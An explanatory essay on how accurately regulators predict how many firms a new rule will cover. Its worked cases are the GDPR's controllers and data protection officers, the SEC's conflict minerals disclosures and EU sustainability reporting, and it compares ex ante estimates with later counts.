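# How accurately regulators predict how many actors a new technology rule will cover

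## How a regulator estimates the number of actors a rule will cover

A scope estimate is a regulator's published figure, made before a rule applies, for how many actors, filings or products the rule will cover. For example, a privacy law may come with an estimate of how many companies must appoint a data protection officer, and a chemicals law with an estimate of how many substances manufacturers must register. The figure usually appears in an impact assessment, the official document that sets out a proposed rule's expected effects. Officials in both the EU and the United States estimate a rule's total cost by multiplying the estimated burden on a typical firm by the number of firms, so counting only half the firms halves the cost estimate.

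Economists call an estimate made before a rule applies *ex ante*, and a count made after it has applied for some time *ex post*. The estimate is more accurate when the gap between the two is smaller.

### The duty to publish a count

In the EU, the European Commission, which proposes new laws, is mainly responsible for estimating how many actors a rule will cover. The Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who write impact assessments, contains a formula for paperwork costs called the EU Standard Cost Model. The formula calculates the cost of an obligation by multiplying a price (an hourly rate times the hours each action takes) by a quantity (the number of businesses times how often each must act in a year). Officials therefore have to estimate the number of businesses and explain any assumptions behind that estimate. The results go into an annex on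 who the proposal affects and how. However, officials may leave out parts of the model when they lack the information, and the manual lists the number of businesses affected as one of the things they may lack.

Under the reform in the European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), a proposal too urgent for an impact assessment needs only an analytical paper, which may appear up to three months after the Commission adopts the proposal. The Commission expects the reform to produce more impact assessments overall, but a critic writing in Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, sees it as a way to legitimise curtailed assessments.

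In the UK, the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) independently reviews government departments' assessments and can give one a red rating, meaning that it is not fit for purpose. One common reason for a red rating is that the assessment does not indicate how many small businesses the measure is likely to affect (RPC, 2025).

American agencies make these estimates under two statutes from 1980. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency imposes the same reporting, record-keeping or disclosure requirement on ten or more persons. The agency must first get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and publish a notice that gives "the estimated number of likely respondents", as required by the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements*. The Regulatory Flexibility Act covers small entities, which include small businesses, non-profits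 and local governments. The United States Code's *Initial regulatory flexibility analysis* (2024) requires an estimate, "where feasible", of how many of them a proposed rule will reach. For final rules, the law as published by govinfo requires either an estimate or an explanation of why there is none. An agency can skip the analysis if its head certifies that the rule will not significantly affect many small entities. The Commerce Department did this for an AI reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024).

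In the American system, regulators count both small firms and the people who answer information requests. Neither count is the number of actors covered by a rule that mostly binds large companies and involves little paperwork.

### What depends on the count

Staffing is the clearest example of a need that depends on how many actors a rule covers. The OECD's *Best practice principles for regulatory impact analysis* recommend that governments state in the assessment which institution will enforce a rule and what resources it will need. US agencies must also estimate what each information request will cost the government. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists equipment, overhead and support staff among those costs in *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018). IT needs also depend on the number of actors, since a portal for 500 filers is a different purchase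 from one for 50,000. EU proposals with digital effects come with a financial and digital statement for this sort of planning.

Exemptions depend on the count less directly. A regulator who learns that nine in ten of the firms a rule would cover are tiny has a reason to raise the threshold, and the law encourages this. American agencies must discuss significant alternatives for small entities, which by statute include exemption. In the EU, officials run what the European Commission (2023) describes as an SME test. They consult small and medium-sized enterprises and their associations, then adopt mitigating measures if the results warrant them. The OECD notes that such a test may lead officials to exempt the smallest firms entirely. Each new exemption then changes the number the officials set out to estimate.

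The people who estimate how many firms a rule will cover usually care about the result, because a low count makes the rule easier to support politically. Under its "one in, one out" commitment, the European Commission offsets significant new paperwork costs by cutting existing burdens in the same policy area, so a lower count means less to offset. A minister would also rather defend a bill that affects forty firms than one that affects four thousand. None of this shows that anyone distorts the figures.

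### The estimate as a product

Official guidance tends to treat the count as a single line, "number of businesses". Behind that line stands a chain of multiplications, whether or not anyone writes it out:

N = A × d × t × g × r

Here A is the number of actors in the sector today, d is the share of them that meets the legal definition, and t is the share of those above any size or technical threshold. The term g adjusts for growth before the rule applies, and r adjusts for how firms respond to the rule. The value of r falls below 1 if firms drop a product or stay just under the threshold, and rises above 1 if a licence becomes a selling point and attracts new entrants.

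A is usually the most reliable of the five because someone already keeps a list. The European Commission suggests extrapolating from data held by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and scaling up from a few member states when only those have data. In the cases that GAO examined, the Department of Agriculture took the number of food-assistance applicants from earlier years of the same programme, and the Department of Transportation took the numbers of drivers and carriers from a pocket guide to truck and bus statistics. Such sources work well for an established activity, but a new technology has no earlier years to draw on, and business registers sort firms by industry codes that may predate it. For its AI proposal, the Commerce Department chose the code for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting as the "most apt".

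The share that meets the definition, d, is harder to estimate, since no register records whether a firm satisfies newly drafted legal wording. Regulators survey firms, convene panels, take figures from trade associations or pay consultants for a study, but these methods yield less than one would hope. In *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, OMB's regulatory office advises agencies to consult a representative sample of likely respondents, but not to run a special survey unless directed to. Of 200 large information requests in GAO's review, 113 recorded some consultation beyond the official notice, but the consultation concerned the estimates of burden hours in only 6 of those.

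For t, officials need data on turnover, headcount or tonnage, which registers contain for only some thresholds. For g and r there are often no data, so officials rely on analogy with an earlier rule or on professional judgement, which can be far off. GAO's best example concerns an estimate of time rather than of the number of actors. The Food and Drug Administration once assumed that a pharmacist needs about 5 seconds to give a patient a medication guide, then changed the figure to 3 minutes, 36 times as long, after a distributor objected.

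The EU manual also permits two simplifications that are harmless when a sector is stable but riskier when it is changing. Officials may ignore firms that repeatedly move above and below a reporting threshold, if there are only a few. They also need not predict whether member states will widen the target group when they write a directive into national law.

To see how the errors combine, suppose a regulator plans to license companies that fly heavy cargo drones. It estimates how many companies the rule will cover by multiplying the figures in the middle column. The right-hand column shows the true figures.

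| Input | Regulator's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| Drone operators (A) | 6,000 | 9,000 |
| Share that carries cargo (d) | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those above the weight limit (t) | 10% | 15% |
| Growth before the rule applies (g) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Response of firms (r) | 1 | 1 |
| Companies covered (N) | 144 | 486 |

Three of the inputs are each too low by a factor of 1.5, an error that would not look unreasonable in any one of them. Because the inputs are multiplied together, the rule covers about 3.4 times (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) as many companies as the regulator predicted. If the licensing office hired 12 case officers, planning one for every 12 companies, it needs about 40.

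The direction of each error matters as much as its size. Had one of the three inputs been too high by the same factor, its error would have cancelled one of the others, and the total would have been off by a factor of only 1.5. If each error were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, all three would go in the same direction in one case out of four. Real errors are probably less independent. An official who pictures the drone business too narrowly will underestimate the number of operators, the share that carries cargo and the share with heavy aircraft, all for the same reason.

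### Counting afterwards

The error ratio is the actual count divided by the predicted count, in the same unit. A ratio of 1 means the prediction was exact, and a ratio above 1 means the regulator predicted too few. The drone regulator predicted 144 and the actual count was 486, so its ratio is about 3.4. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large errors in opposite directions. If the prediction is a range, each end has its own ratio. The ratio is undefined if the prediction is zero.

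"Actual count" can mean at least three things: the number of actors the law applies to (covered), the number that have reported themselves to the regulator (registered), or the number that meet its requirements (compliant). If 300 of the 486 covered drone companies register, and 210 of those meet every condition of the licence, the prediction of 144 has an error ratio of 3.4 against covered companies, 2.1 against registered ones and 1.5 against compliant ones.

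EU estimates should be compared with the number of actors a rule covers, because the European Commission has its officials assume that every entity concerned will comply fully. Afterwards, however, an authority mostly has registrations to count. If there are fewer than predicted, the estimate may have been too high or many firms may be ignoring the law, and it is impossible to tell which from the register alone. The register can also overstate the number of covered actors when firms outside the law's reach sign up to be safe.

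*Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) explains that paperwork estimates multiply the number of respondents by how often they respond and how long each response takes. The most prominent total is therefore often hours or responses, not respondents. If the 486 drone companies report every quarter, they send 1,944 filings a year. Dividing that figure by the predicted 144 companies gives an error ratio of 13.5, which is meaningless because it compares filings with companies.

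The count also depends on how "person" is defined. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (1995), the test of ten or more persons includes separately incorporated subsidiaries to which a company can be expected to pass the request, so a parent with nine subsidiaries can count as ten persons. The regulation also deems any rule of general applicability to involve ten or more persons, however many it actually covers, so an agency can have to give the public a respondent count for a rule that binds only three companies.

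Often nobody later counts the firms a rule covers. Many rules impose duties without creating a register, so there is no list to consult. The text may also change after the estimate, because the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, amend what the Commission proposes. A substantial amendment might, for example, extend a proposal to small firms. According to the European Commission, the Parliament no longer assesses the impact of its own amendments and the Council never has. The published estimate then applies to the original proposal rather than the law that passed. The OECD singles out substantially amended laws as ones that governments should evaluate afterwards.

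The United States comes closest to checking such estimates routinely. OMB approves an information request for at most three years, and when an agency reviews an existing request, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency collection of information responsibilities* (2014) requires it to evaluate the burden that the request has imposed. The agency can then replace a guess with a count. But GAO found errors that both the agencies and OMB had missed, including one that overstated the time burden by more than 12 million hours. The Congressional Research Service quotes OMB as saying that measuring burden is "often difficult and imprecise in the absolute", although consistent measures of change are possible. That is little help for a rule on a new technology, because there is no earlier figure to measure change from.

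Rules for the most advanced AI models use compute thresholds, which are legal limits set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, while the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set its reporting threshold for models at 10^26, ten times higher. In the formula, the estimate depends mostly on t, because many firms develop AI but very few train models that large. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds and expected that number to grow as the technology advanced. One company can train several models above the threshold, so the number of models can exceed the number of developers.

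## GDPR: a broad definition and no list of who meets it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. Most of its duties fall on data controllers, which are any person, company, public authority or other body that decides why and how to process personal data. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, and even storing it counts as processing, so a bakery with a staff rota is a controller. The law has no general size threshold, so in the earlier formula the number of controllers depends almost entirely on the number of organisations (A) and the share that meets the definition (d).

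Nobody keeps a list of controllers. The closest substitute was the old notification system, under which controllers told their national data protection authority what they were doing with personal data. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2012) for the GDPR put the number of notifications at about 650,000 a year, but one controller could file several, and some countries exempted nearly everyone. Businesses found the system bureaucratic and the authorities wanted to simplify it, so the GDPR abolished it. The Commission warned that without notifications some authorities might struggle to keep an overview of data processing.

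### From 21 million firms to 8.8 million controllers

The European Commission had no list to consult, so it started from Eurostat's figure of 21,003,900 enterprises in the EU in 2008. It noted that all of them could be controllers, since businesses hold data on their employees and customers. It multiplied the total by 42% to get an estimate of 8,821,638 controllers.

The 42% came from a consultation of small and medium-sized firms that drew 383 voluntary replies. About 36% of respondents had a privacy policy on their website, and about 48% at least sometimes gave people the information the 1995 directive required. The midpoint is 42%. Both figures measure compliance with the existing rules, so the Commission used a compliance rate where the calculation called for d. The count therefore left out any shop that kept customer records but ignored the directive, even though the law applied to it.

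Counting only 8.8 million firms was defensible for estimating what the directive's paperwork was costing, because a firm that ignores a law spends nothing on it. But the Commission apparently used the same number to estimate the cost of the new law. Four hours of clerical work at €50 an hour, repeated every three years, comes to about €590 million a year for 8.8 million firms. The Commission's figure for the new duty to demonstrate compliance is €600 million, "assuming 100% compliance by data controllers". The same calculation for all 21 million enterprises would give €1.4 billion.

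A more suitable question in the same survey asked firms whether they had ever declared their data processing to the authority. In response, 21.7% said they did not process any personal data, though some of them had probably overlooked their payroll records. Another 62.4% gave answers implying that they did process personal data, and the rest did not know or left the question blank. Taking 62.4% as d gives 13.1 million controllers, and counting all firms except the 21.7% gives 16.4 million.

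In another annex, on data protection officers, the Commission assumed, without citing a source, that half of all small and medium-sized firms were controllers, which gave 9.8 million. Neither that figure nor the 21 million includes public bodies, for which the Commission found no reliable statistics, or companies outside the EU. The 21 million also excludes banks and insurers.

Nobody has counted controllers afterwards, so the estimate's error ratio is unknown. If practically every enterprise is a controller, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 2.4.

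### Data protection officers: from headcount to judgement

The GDPR requires certain organisations to appoint a data protection officer, an expert who independently monitors their compliance. They must give the officer's contact details to the data protection authority, so these notifications can be counted.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) would have required a data protection officer at public authorities, companies with 250 or more employees, and smaller companies whose core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people. The size test made part of the estimate easy, because Eurostat publishes the number of large firms. The Commission's impact assessment put that number at 40,000, or 0.2% of all enterprises. It assumed that all of them would need an officer and that 90% already had staff doing similar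 work, which left 4,000 officers to hire at €80,000 a year each.

The Commission conceded that it could not reliably determine how many smaller firms carried out risky processing, so it made a simplifying assumption. The text puts the share at 0.001% of small and medium-sized controllers, or 98 firms. The table gives 9,800, because whoever filled it in multiplied by 0.001, which is 0.1%, not 0.001%. Both figures appear in the published version, and the Commission gave no evidence for either percentage.

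Negotiators dropped the size test. In 2014 the European Parliament preferred a test based on the number of people whose data a company processes, with a threshold of 5,000 a year. In 2015 the Council wanted to leave the matter largely to national law. The final text, Article 37, applies to public authorities other than courts, and to organisations whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records. It does not define "large scale". A private clinic chain with 200 staff may need a data protection officer while a steelworks with 3,000 does not. As with the AI Act's high-risk category, no business register records which organisations meet the test. The Commission's figure of 40,000 therefore applies only to the abandoned size test, and there appears to be no official estimate for Article 37.

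The best-known predictions for the final test come from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and are not a regulator's own. In April 2016 it estimated that organisations would need at least 28,000 officers. It reached this figure by adding up:

- 11,790 large companies outside finance, including all those in information and communication and up to half of those in transport, hospitality and professional services
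- 7,761 financial institutions and life insurers
- 4,500 American companies that had signed up to Safe Harbor, a transatlantic data-transfer scheme
- about 4,000 officers for the public sector, on the assumption that 19,000 large agencies would share one officer between five.

IAPP left out every company with fewer than 250 employees, to be conservative, while acknowledging that many of them would need an officer.

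In November 2016, Pfeifle and Heimes raised the figure to 75,000 in *Study* by extending it to the rest of the world. They doubled the American component to 9,000, which they matched to the United States' 17.1% share of the EU's trade, and assigned data protection officers to every other trading partner in the same proportion. China got 7,568 and Uruguay 51. The 75,000 is a minimum in the headline ("at least") and a maximum in the text ("as many as").

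In *Study* (2019), again for IAPP, Fennessy collected registration data from the authorities of 12 countries a year after the law took effect. Those authorities had received at least 376,306 registrations. She used the number of enterprises in each country to extrapolate to the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered an officer.

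| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2012 | Large EU firms needing an officer under the proposed test | 40,000 |
| European Commission, 2012 | Smaller EU firms with risky processing | 9,800 |
| IAPP, April 2016 | Officers needed in the EU and by some US firms | 28,000 |
| Pfeifle and Heimes, November 2016 | Officers needed worldwide | 75,000 |
| Fennessy, 2019 | Organisations in the EEA that had registered an officer | 500,000 |

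The ratio of 500,000 organisations to 28,000 officers, about 18, is not an error ratio, because one officer can serve many organisations. In France, Fennessy found almost 52,000 registered organisations and fewer than 18,000 officers.

The comparison can be made in organisations or in officers. The 500,000 organisations are about 13 times the roughly 38,600 in IAPP's inputs for the EU (19,551 companies and 19,000 public agencies). If organisations everywhere shared officers as the French did, the 500,000 would have about 173,000 officers, roughly 7 times the 23,600 that IAPP predicted for the EU. IAPP's worldwide prediction of 75,000 officers has no ratio because nobody has counted officers worldwide.

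Germany complicates the comparison because it accounts for close to 200,000 of the 500,000 organisations, and its national law already required a data protection officer in any company with at least 10 people working on automated data processing. Even if Germany is removed from the count but left in the prediction, the ratio is still about 8.

Some organisations probably registered an officer the law did not require. In a survey that Pfeifle and Heimes cite, 80% of respondents planned to appoint an officer, but the respondents were IAPP members and newsletter readers, so the share among ordinary companies was surely lower. Other organisations needed an officer and never registered one, and nobody knows how large either group is.

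Most of the shortfall probably comes from the decision to leave out small firms. There were 19.6 million of them, so if only 1% needed an officer, that would add 196,000 organisations, seven times IAPP's entire prediction of 28,000. The prediction was correct as a minimum but not much use for planning.

The Commission's figures look somewhat better when public bodies are excluded. Public bodies made up 18% of registrations in Ireland and 35% in Italy. If those shares are typical, roughly 195,000 to 246,000 private organisations outside Germany had registered an officer, four to five times the 49,800 that the Commission expected under its own, different test.

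### Firms abroad and rulings in Luxembourg

Article 3 also extends the GDPR to organisations with no establishment in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. These organisations are harder to count. The European Commission foresaw that the rule might discourage some foreign companies from doing business in the EU, but did not estimate how many it would affect.

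The closest thing to an estimate is the trade-based extrapolation by Pfeifle and Heimes, but trade is a poor guide to who handles Europeans' data. They assigned Russia 3,068 officers, although much of what it exported to the EU at the time was oil and gas. A foreign app developer with a million European users and no revenue from them adds nothing to the trade figures, yet the law may well apply to it. Some firms also stopped serving Europeans, a response that r is meant to capture. The *Los Angeles Times* and several other American newspapers, for example, blocked European readers when the GDPR took effect.

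The EU's Court of Justice read the definitions broadly. Several of the main rulings concern the 1995 directive, whose core definitions the GDPR largely kept. In *Breyer* (2016), the court held that a visitor's changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the internet provider's help. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

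The court also widened the meaning of "controller". Eleven days after the GDPR took effect, it ruled in *Wirtschaftsakademie* that a training company with a Facebook page was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data of the page's visitors, although the company received only anonymous statistics. In *Fashion ID* (2019), it ruled that an online clothes shop with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was also jointly responsible for visitors' data, but only for collecting it and sending it to Facebook.

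These rulings probably added few actors. A training company with employees and students, for example, was already a controller before it had a Facebook page. But the rulings made each organisation responsible for more processing, so more organisations might be monitoring people on a large scale. They could therefore have changed an estimate of the number of data protection officers a good deal, while hardly changing an estimate of the number of controllers.

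In September 2025, however, the court held that data with the names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot reverse the coding. Two months later the Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the Parliament.

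### An exemption that few firms could use

The GDPR has one size-based exemption. Article 30 requires organisations to keep a record of their data processing, but Article 30(5) exempts those with fewer than 250 employees, nominally 99.8% of EU enterprises. *Commission to offer mid-cap companies data protection relief in simplification plan* (Armangau and Kroet, 2025) even describes such companies as exempt from "the data privacy rules".

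In practice the exemption is narrow. An organisation loses it if its processing is more than occasional, includes sensitive data or is likely to put people's rights at risk. A company that pays its staff every month processes their data regularly. It may therefore have to keep the same records of its personnel data as a large company, as the law firm BCLP explains in *GDPR Privacy FAQs*. An estimate based on the 250-employee threshold would have been wrong for almost every small employer in the EU, because their processing of staff data is more than occasional.

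In May 2025 the Commission proposed to widen the exemption in a separate package called Omnibus IV. A draft from shortly before the announcement set the limit at 500 employees, but the published proposal raised it to 750. Under the proposal's new conditions, according to the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, a company below the limit would have to keep records only for processing likely to result in a high risk to people's rights.

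The Commission estimated that the package would cover about 38,000 "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but are not yet large. That is a reasonable count of the firms that the higher limit would bring in, but a poor guide to how many would gain from the record-keeping change, because the new conditions also apply to the millions of smaller firms that could not use the old exemption. How many of those firms gain depends on how many do nothing high-risk, and no statistics office collects that figure. FEDMA, a marketing trade body, expected in *GDPR record-keeping simplification* (2025) that most businesses would still need to keep records.

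The limit has since risen again. Negotiators for the Council and the Parliament reached a provisional deal on 9 June 2026, the Cyprus News Agency reported. In November the Parliament adopted the exemption for companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, which still excludes high-risk processing, according to Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD : le registre allégé pour les entreprises de moins de 1 000 salariés* (2026). Under the EU's usual procedure, the Council must adopt the same text before it becomes law. The estimate of 38,000 was for the earlier limit of 750.

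### Does a near-universal law need a count?

A defender of the Commission could reply that little of this matters. If a law covers practically every organisation, the number covered is the number of organisations, which statistics offices know well enough. A bakery has the same duties whether the total is 9 million or 21 million, and no authority was ever going to inspect every organisation.

This is largely right about the total, apart from its effect on the cost estimate. It works less well for the data protection authorities, whose workload depends on how many organisations report something and how many people complain. The European Commission made one forecast of this kind, for data breaches, which the GDPR requires organisations in every sector to report. It extrapolated from 319 reports in the UK to estimate that telecoms companies were already reporting 3,000 breaches a year. It estimated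 that extending the duty to all sectors would add 1,000. But in the Commission's survey, 7.1% of small firms said they had experienced a breach at some point. If that share applied to all 8.8 million controllers, it would amount to more than 600,000 firms.

In the GDPR's first year, authorities received about 89,000 breach notifications, according to figures the Commission released in May 2019. That is 22 times the 4,000 notifications predicted, even though the final law was the more lenient version, which exempts breaches that are unlikely to put anyone at risk. The authorities also received about 144,000 queries and complaints that year.

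National data protection authorities were not well prepared for the GDPR. In 2012 the Commission had already named Austria, Romania and Slovakia as countries whose authorities were short of resources. It wanted governments to fund the authorities properly but found the cost difficult to estimate. Its main staffing figure was for ten extra posts at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The national authorities' combined staff grew by 42% between 2016 and 2019, according to the Commission's 2020 review of the law.

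A better forecast might not have brought data protection authorities more money, because governments set the budgets and some had neglected their authorities for years. But a finance ministry that expects 4,000 breach reports across the EU has little reason to pay for enough staff to handle 89,000.

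## Financial reporting rules: known companies, unknown facts about them

Much of the trouble with the GDPR estimates came from the lack of a list of controllers. Financial regulators start with a list of companies. Companies that offer shares to the public in the United States file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the SEC knows their names, industries, sales and assets. It still predicted four and a half times as many filers under a 2012 rule as it got in the first year. The rule depended on whether a company's products contained certain metals, and the SEC had no record of that.

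### From 14,692 annual reports to 5,994 companies

The rule covers "conflict minerals" (tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold), which armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) mine and trade to raise money. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told the SEC to make companies disclose whether the minerals in their products came from the DRC or a neighbouring country. The duty applies to any company that reports to the SEC and makes a product, or contracts with someone else to make it, if one of the minerals is "necessary to the functionality or production" of that product.

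An electronics company almost certainly has to file, because solder contains tin and many capacitors contain tantalum, but a bank usually does not. A retailer with an own-brand toaster may have to file, depending on how much influence it has over what goes into the toaster. The rule has no size threshold, so the result of the earlier formula depends almost entirely on d, the share of companies that meets the definition.

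The estimate goes back to the SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2010), the proposal for the rule, and has three steps:

1. The SEC started from the annual reports it receives: 13,545 on the form for domestic companies and 1,147 on two forms for foreign ones, or 14,692 in all.
2. It estimated that 5,551 of the domestic reports and 443 of the foreign ones came from companies with necessary conflict minerals. That makes 5,994 companies, or 41%.
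3. It assumed that 20% of those, or 1,199 companies, would have to file a full Conflict Minerals Report with an independent audit. The others would only have to make a short disclosure.

Such exact figures in the second step suggest that the SEC sorted companies by industry code and counted whole industries. The SEC could use these codes to rule out most banks, but not to tell whether a particular manufacturer's products contain tungsten.

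The SEC based the 20% in the third step on the DRC's share of world mineral production, which is about 15% to 20% for tantalum and much less for the other three minerals. It assumed that about a fifth of companies would have a Congolese connection. But the share of companies could be much higher, because a manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers may have some Congolese tantalum in its products, and under the proposal a company that could not rule this out also had to file the full report. In their comments, a manufacturers' association and a university group put the share of companies at 75%, and an electronics association put it at nearly 100%. The SEC raised its figure to 75%, or 4,496 companies, in the final rule.

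It did not revise the 5,994, although the final rule was narrower than the proposal in several ways. Mining companies no longer counted as manufacturers. A mineral used in production now had to remain in the finished product, which removed catalysts, and a company with only slight influence over a contractor's product no longer had to file for it. The SEC acknowledged that the change on production "may decrease the number of issuers that are covered". ("Issuers" are companies that issue securities.)

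Commenters argued about the cost per company instead. Their estimates of the total cost ranged from $388 million to $16 billion. The SEC raised its own figure for outside professional costs from $71 million to $1.18 billion a year. It reconsidered computer systems, audit fees, staff hours and the number of suppliers, then multiplied the results by the same 5,994 companies, as the main commenters had done. It expected new computer systems to cost about $250,000 per company, or $1.5 billion in total. For the 1,321 companies that filed in the first year, they would cost $330 million.

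The SEC also had to estimate the number of suppliers, which the rule does not cover but which have to answer their customers' questions. The university group's analysis implied more than 860,000. The manufacturers' association counted 278,000 small and medium-sized manufacturers but thought only one in five supplied a company that had to file. The SEC preferred 278,000 because it was closer to the Census Bureau's figure of 266,175 for all American manufacturers. One of its two cost calculations uses all 278,000, and the other uses a fifth of them, 55,600. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2013), published before the first filings, repeated the larger figure, with roughly 280,000 suppliers that could sell to roughly 6,000 reporting companies. Suppliers file nothing with the SEC, so there is no later count to compare with these figures.

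### How many companies filed

Companies file their conflict minerals disclosures once a year on Form SD, so the number of filings equals the number of companies filing. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2023) gives the totals for the first nine years.

| Year | Companies that filed | Change from previous year | Error ratio (prediction: 5,994) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | – | 0.22 |
| 2015 | 1,283 | −38 | 0.21 |
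| 2016 | 1,230 | −53 | 0.21 |
| 2017 | 1,165 | −65 | 0.19 |
| 2018 | 1,117 | −48 | 0.19 |
| 2019 | 1,083 | −34 | 0.18 |
| 2020 | 1,057 | −26 | 0.18 |
| 2021 | 1,021 | −36 | 0.17 |
| 2022 | 1,005 | −16 | 0.17 |

In 2023 the number rose for the first time, according to GAO.

These ratios compare covered companies with registered ones, so part of the shortfall may be companies that should have filed but did not. In the first year, 4,673 fewer companies filed than the SEC had predicted. Over the next eight years, the number of filers fell by another 316, or 24%. GAO's explanations mostly concern this later decline, although the first-year gap is about 15 times as large.

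SEC officials told GAO that the 24% fall may be due to mergers and changes in what companies do. Both are plausible, because two filings become one when one filer buys another, and a company that sells its factories may no longer have anything to report. However, neither explains the gap in 2014.

Some people in the industry gave GAO a different reason, that companies do not expect the SEC to punish them for not filing. The rule's history makes this plausible. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that part of the rule violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to say that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". After the final judgment in April 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against companies that filed only the short disclosure. Companies still had to file Form SD, but the law firm Cooley reports in *GAO Reports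 On Conflict Minerals Compliance In 2022* (2023) that those GAO interviewed thought the staff's 2014 and 2017 guidance may have led some companies not to file at all.

Reduced fear of the SEC after the 2017 announcement may account for a few dozen of the missing filers, but it can hardly account for thousands. If the announcement had persuaded many companies to stop filing, the numbers should have dropped sharply afterwards. The largest annual fall did come in 2017, when the deadline was less than two months after the announcement, but it was only 65 companies, compared with 53 the year before. The decline then slowed to an average of 32 companies a year.

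### Could 4,673 companies have broken the law?

If the SEC's estimate was right, 78% of the covered companies failed to file in the rule's first year. This is hard to believe of companies that already file annual reports and generally employ securities lawyers, especially when the rule was the subject of a well-known lawsuit. A lower rate of non-filing is quite possible, but the estimate would still have been much too high. If one covered company in three failed to file, the rule covered about 1,980 companies in 2014, and the SEC's estimate was three times that number. If half failed to file, the estimate was 2.3 times the number of covered companies.

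Most of the first gap was therefore probably due to an overestimate. The 1,321 filers are 9% of the SEC's total of 14,692 annual reports, not 41%, and the true share is likely closer to 9%.

Nobody knows exactly which companies the SEC's conflict minerals rule covers, partly because the SEC chose not to define the rule's two most important phrases, "contract to manufacture" and "necessary to the functionality or production". It wanted to give companies flexibility, and warned that some might read the words too broadly and others might be less rigorous. Two retailers selling the same toaster could therefore reach different conclusions in good faith. SEC staff told GAO that each company is responsible for deciding whether the rule applies to it.

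GAO's reviews cannot settle the matter either, because each year GAO read a random sample of filings, usually 100, and its results apply only to companies that filed. To measure non-filing, someone would have to sample the rest of the SEC's list and check what those companies make. A few hundred annual reports and product catalogues would probably be enough for a rough answer. This check is possible because the SEC's list is complete, whereas no such check was possible for the GDPR.

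The SEC eventually replaced its estimate. Its *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, for a different rule adopted in December 2020, put the existing total for Form SD at 1,481 responses a year. Of these, 617 belonged to an earlier version of that other rule, which leaves 864 for conflict minerals. The old estimate had been far too high, but the new one was somewhat too low, since 1,057 companies filed in 2020. By then, anyone could count the filings in the SEC's public database.

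Conflict minerals filers are now harder to count. Oil, gas and mining companies also use Form SD to disclose their payments to governments under the other rule, so the total number of forms overstates the number of conflict minerals filers. The GAO report of October 2024 was the last that Congress had required, according to Cooley (2024), so GAO no longer has a standing duty to count the filers. Companies still had to file by 1 June 2026, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

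### The audits that never came

The SEC's prediction about audits under the same rule looks far worse. It expected 4,496 companies to file an audited report, but GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2017) found that 4 companies filed an audit in 2014, 6 in 2015 and 19 in 2016. In 2022, 7 did. Using the 2014 count, the error ratio would be about 0.001.

But this ratio is weak evidence of how well the SEC forecasts. Five weeks before the first deadline, its staff responded to the appeals court by dropping the audit requirement except for companies that chose to call their products "DRC conflict free", which almost none wanted to do. The final rule had let companies that could not trace their minerals skip the audit for the first two years, or four if they were small, so the prediction was already too high for 2014. But after the staff's decision, nobody could find out how many audits the original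 rule would have produced.

The SEC badly misjudged how many companies would file, but its prediction that 75% of covered companies would need a full report seems to have been roughly right. An estimated 96% of companies that filed in 2016, and 89% in 2022, investigated their supply chains in detail, the step that usually leads to a full report.

Unlike many forecasts for reporting rules, the estimate of 5,994 got a fair test, because neither the court nor the staff removed the duty to file.

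### Sustainability reporting in the EU

The EU has made large companies report on their environmental and social impact under two successive directives. In 2013, the European Commission proposed that the first directive cover all large companies with more than 500 employees, which it expected to be about 18,000. Negotiators limited the duty to "public-interest entities" of that size, meaning listed companies, banks, insurers and any others that a national government designates. The Commission estimated that the directive, as adopted in 2014, would cover about 6,000 companies and groups.

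When the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2014 directive in 2021, it estimated that the directive covered about 11,700 companies, nearly twice the early estimate. The 2021 figure was better informed, but it was still an estimate and not a count of published reports.

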